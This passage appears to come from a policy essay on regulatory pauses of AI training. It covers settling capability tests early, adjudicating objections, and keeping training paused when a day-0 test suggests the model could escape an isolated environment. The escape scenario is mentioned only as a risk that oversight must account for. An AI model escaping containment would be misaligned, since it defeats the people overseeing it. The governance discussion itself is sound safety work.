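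The table works only if the tests are settled early, because a dispute about them on day 100 would leave the case in the middle row. The regulator should propose them with the original order, and the adjudicator should settle any objection within days. Some warnings would also make the first row unsafe. If the day-0 test suggested that the model could escape from an isolated environment, training it further in one could cause the harm that the pause was meant to prevent. In such cases, the original order should state that training stays paused until someone decides otherwise.
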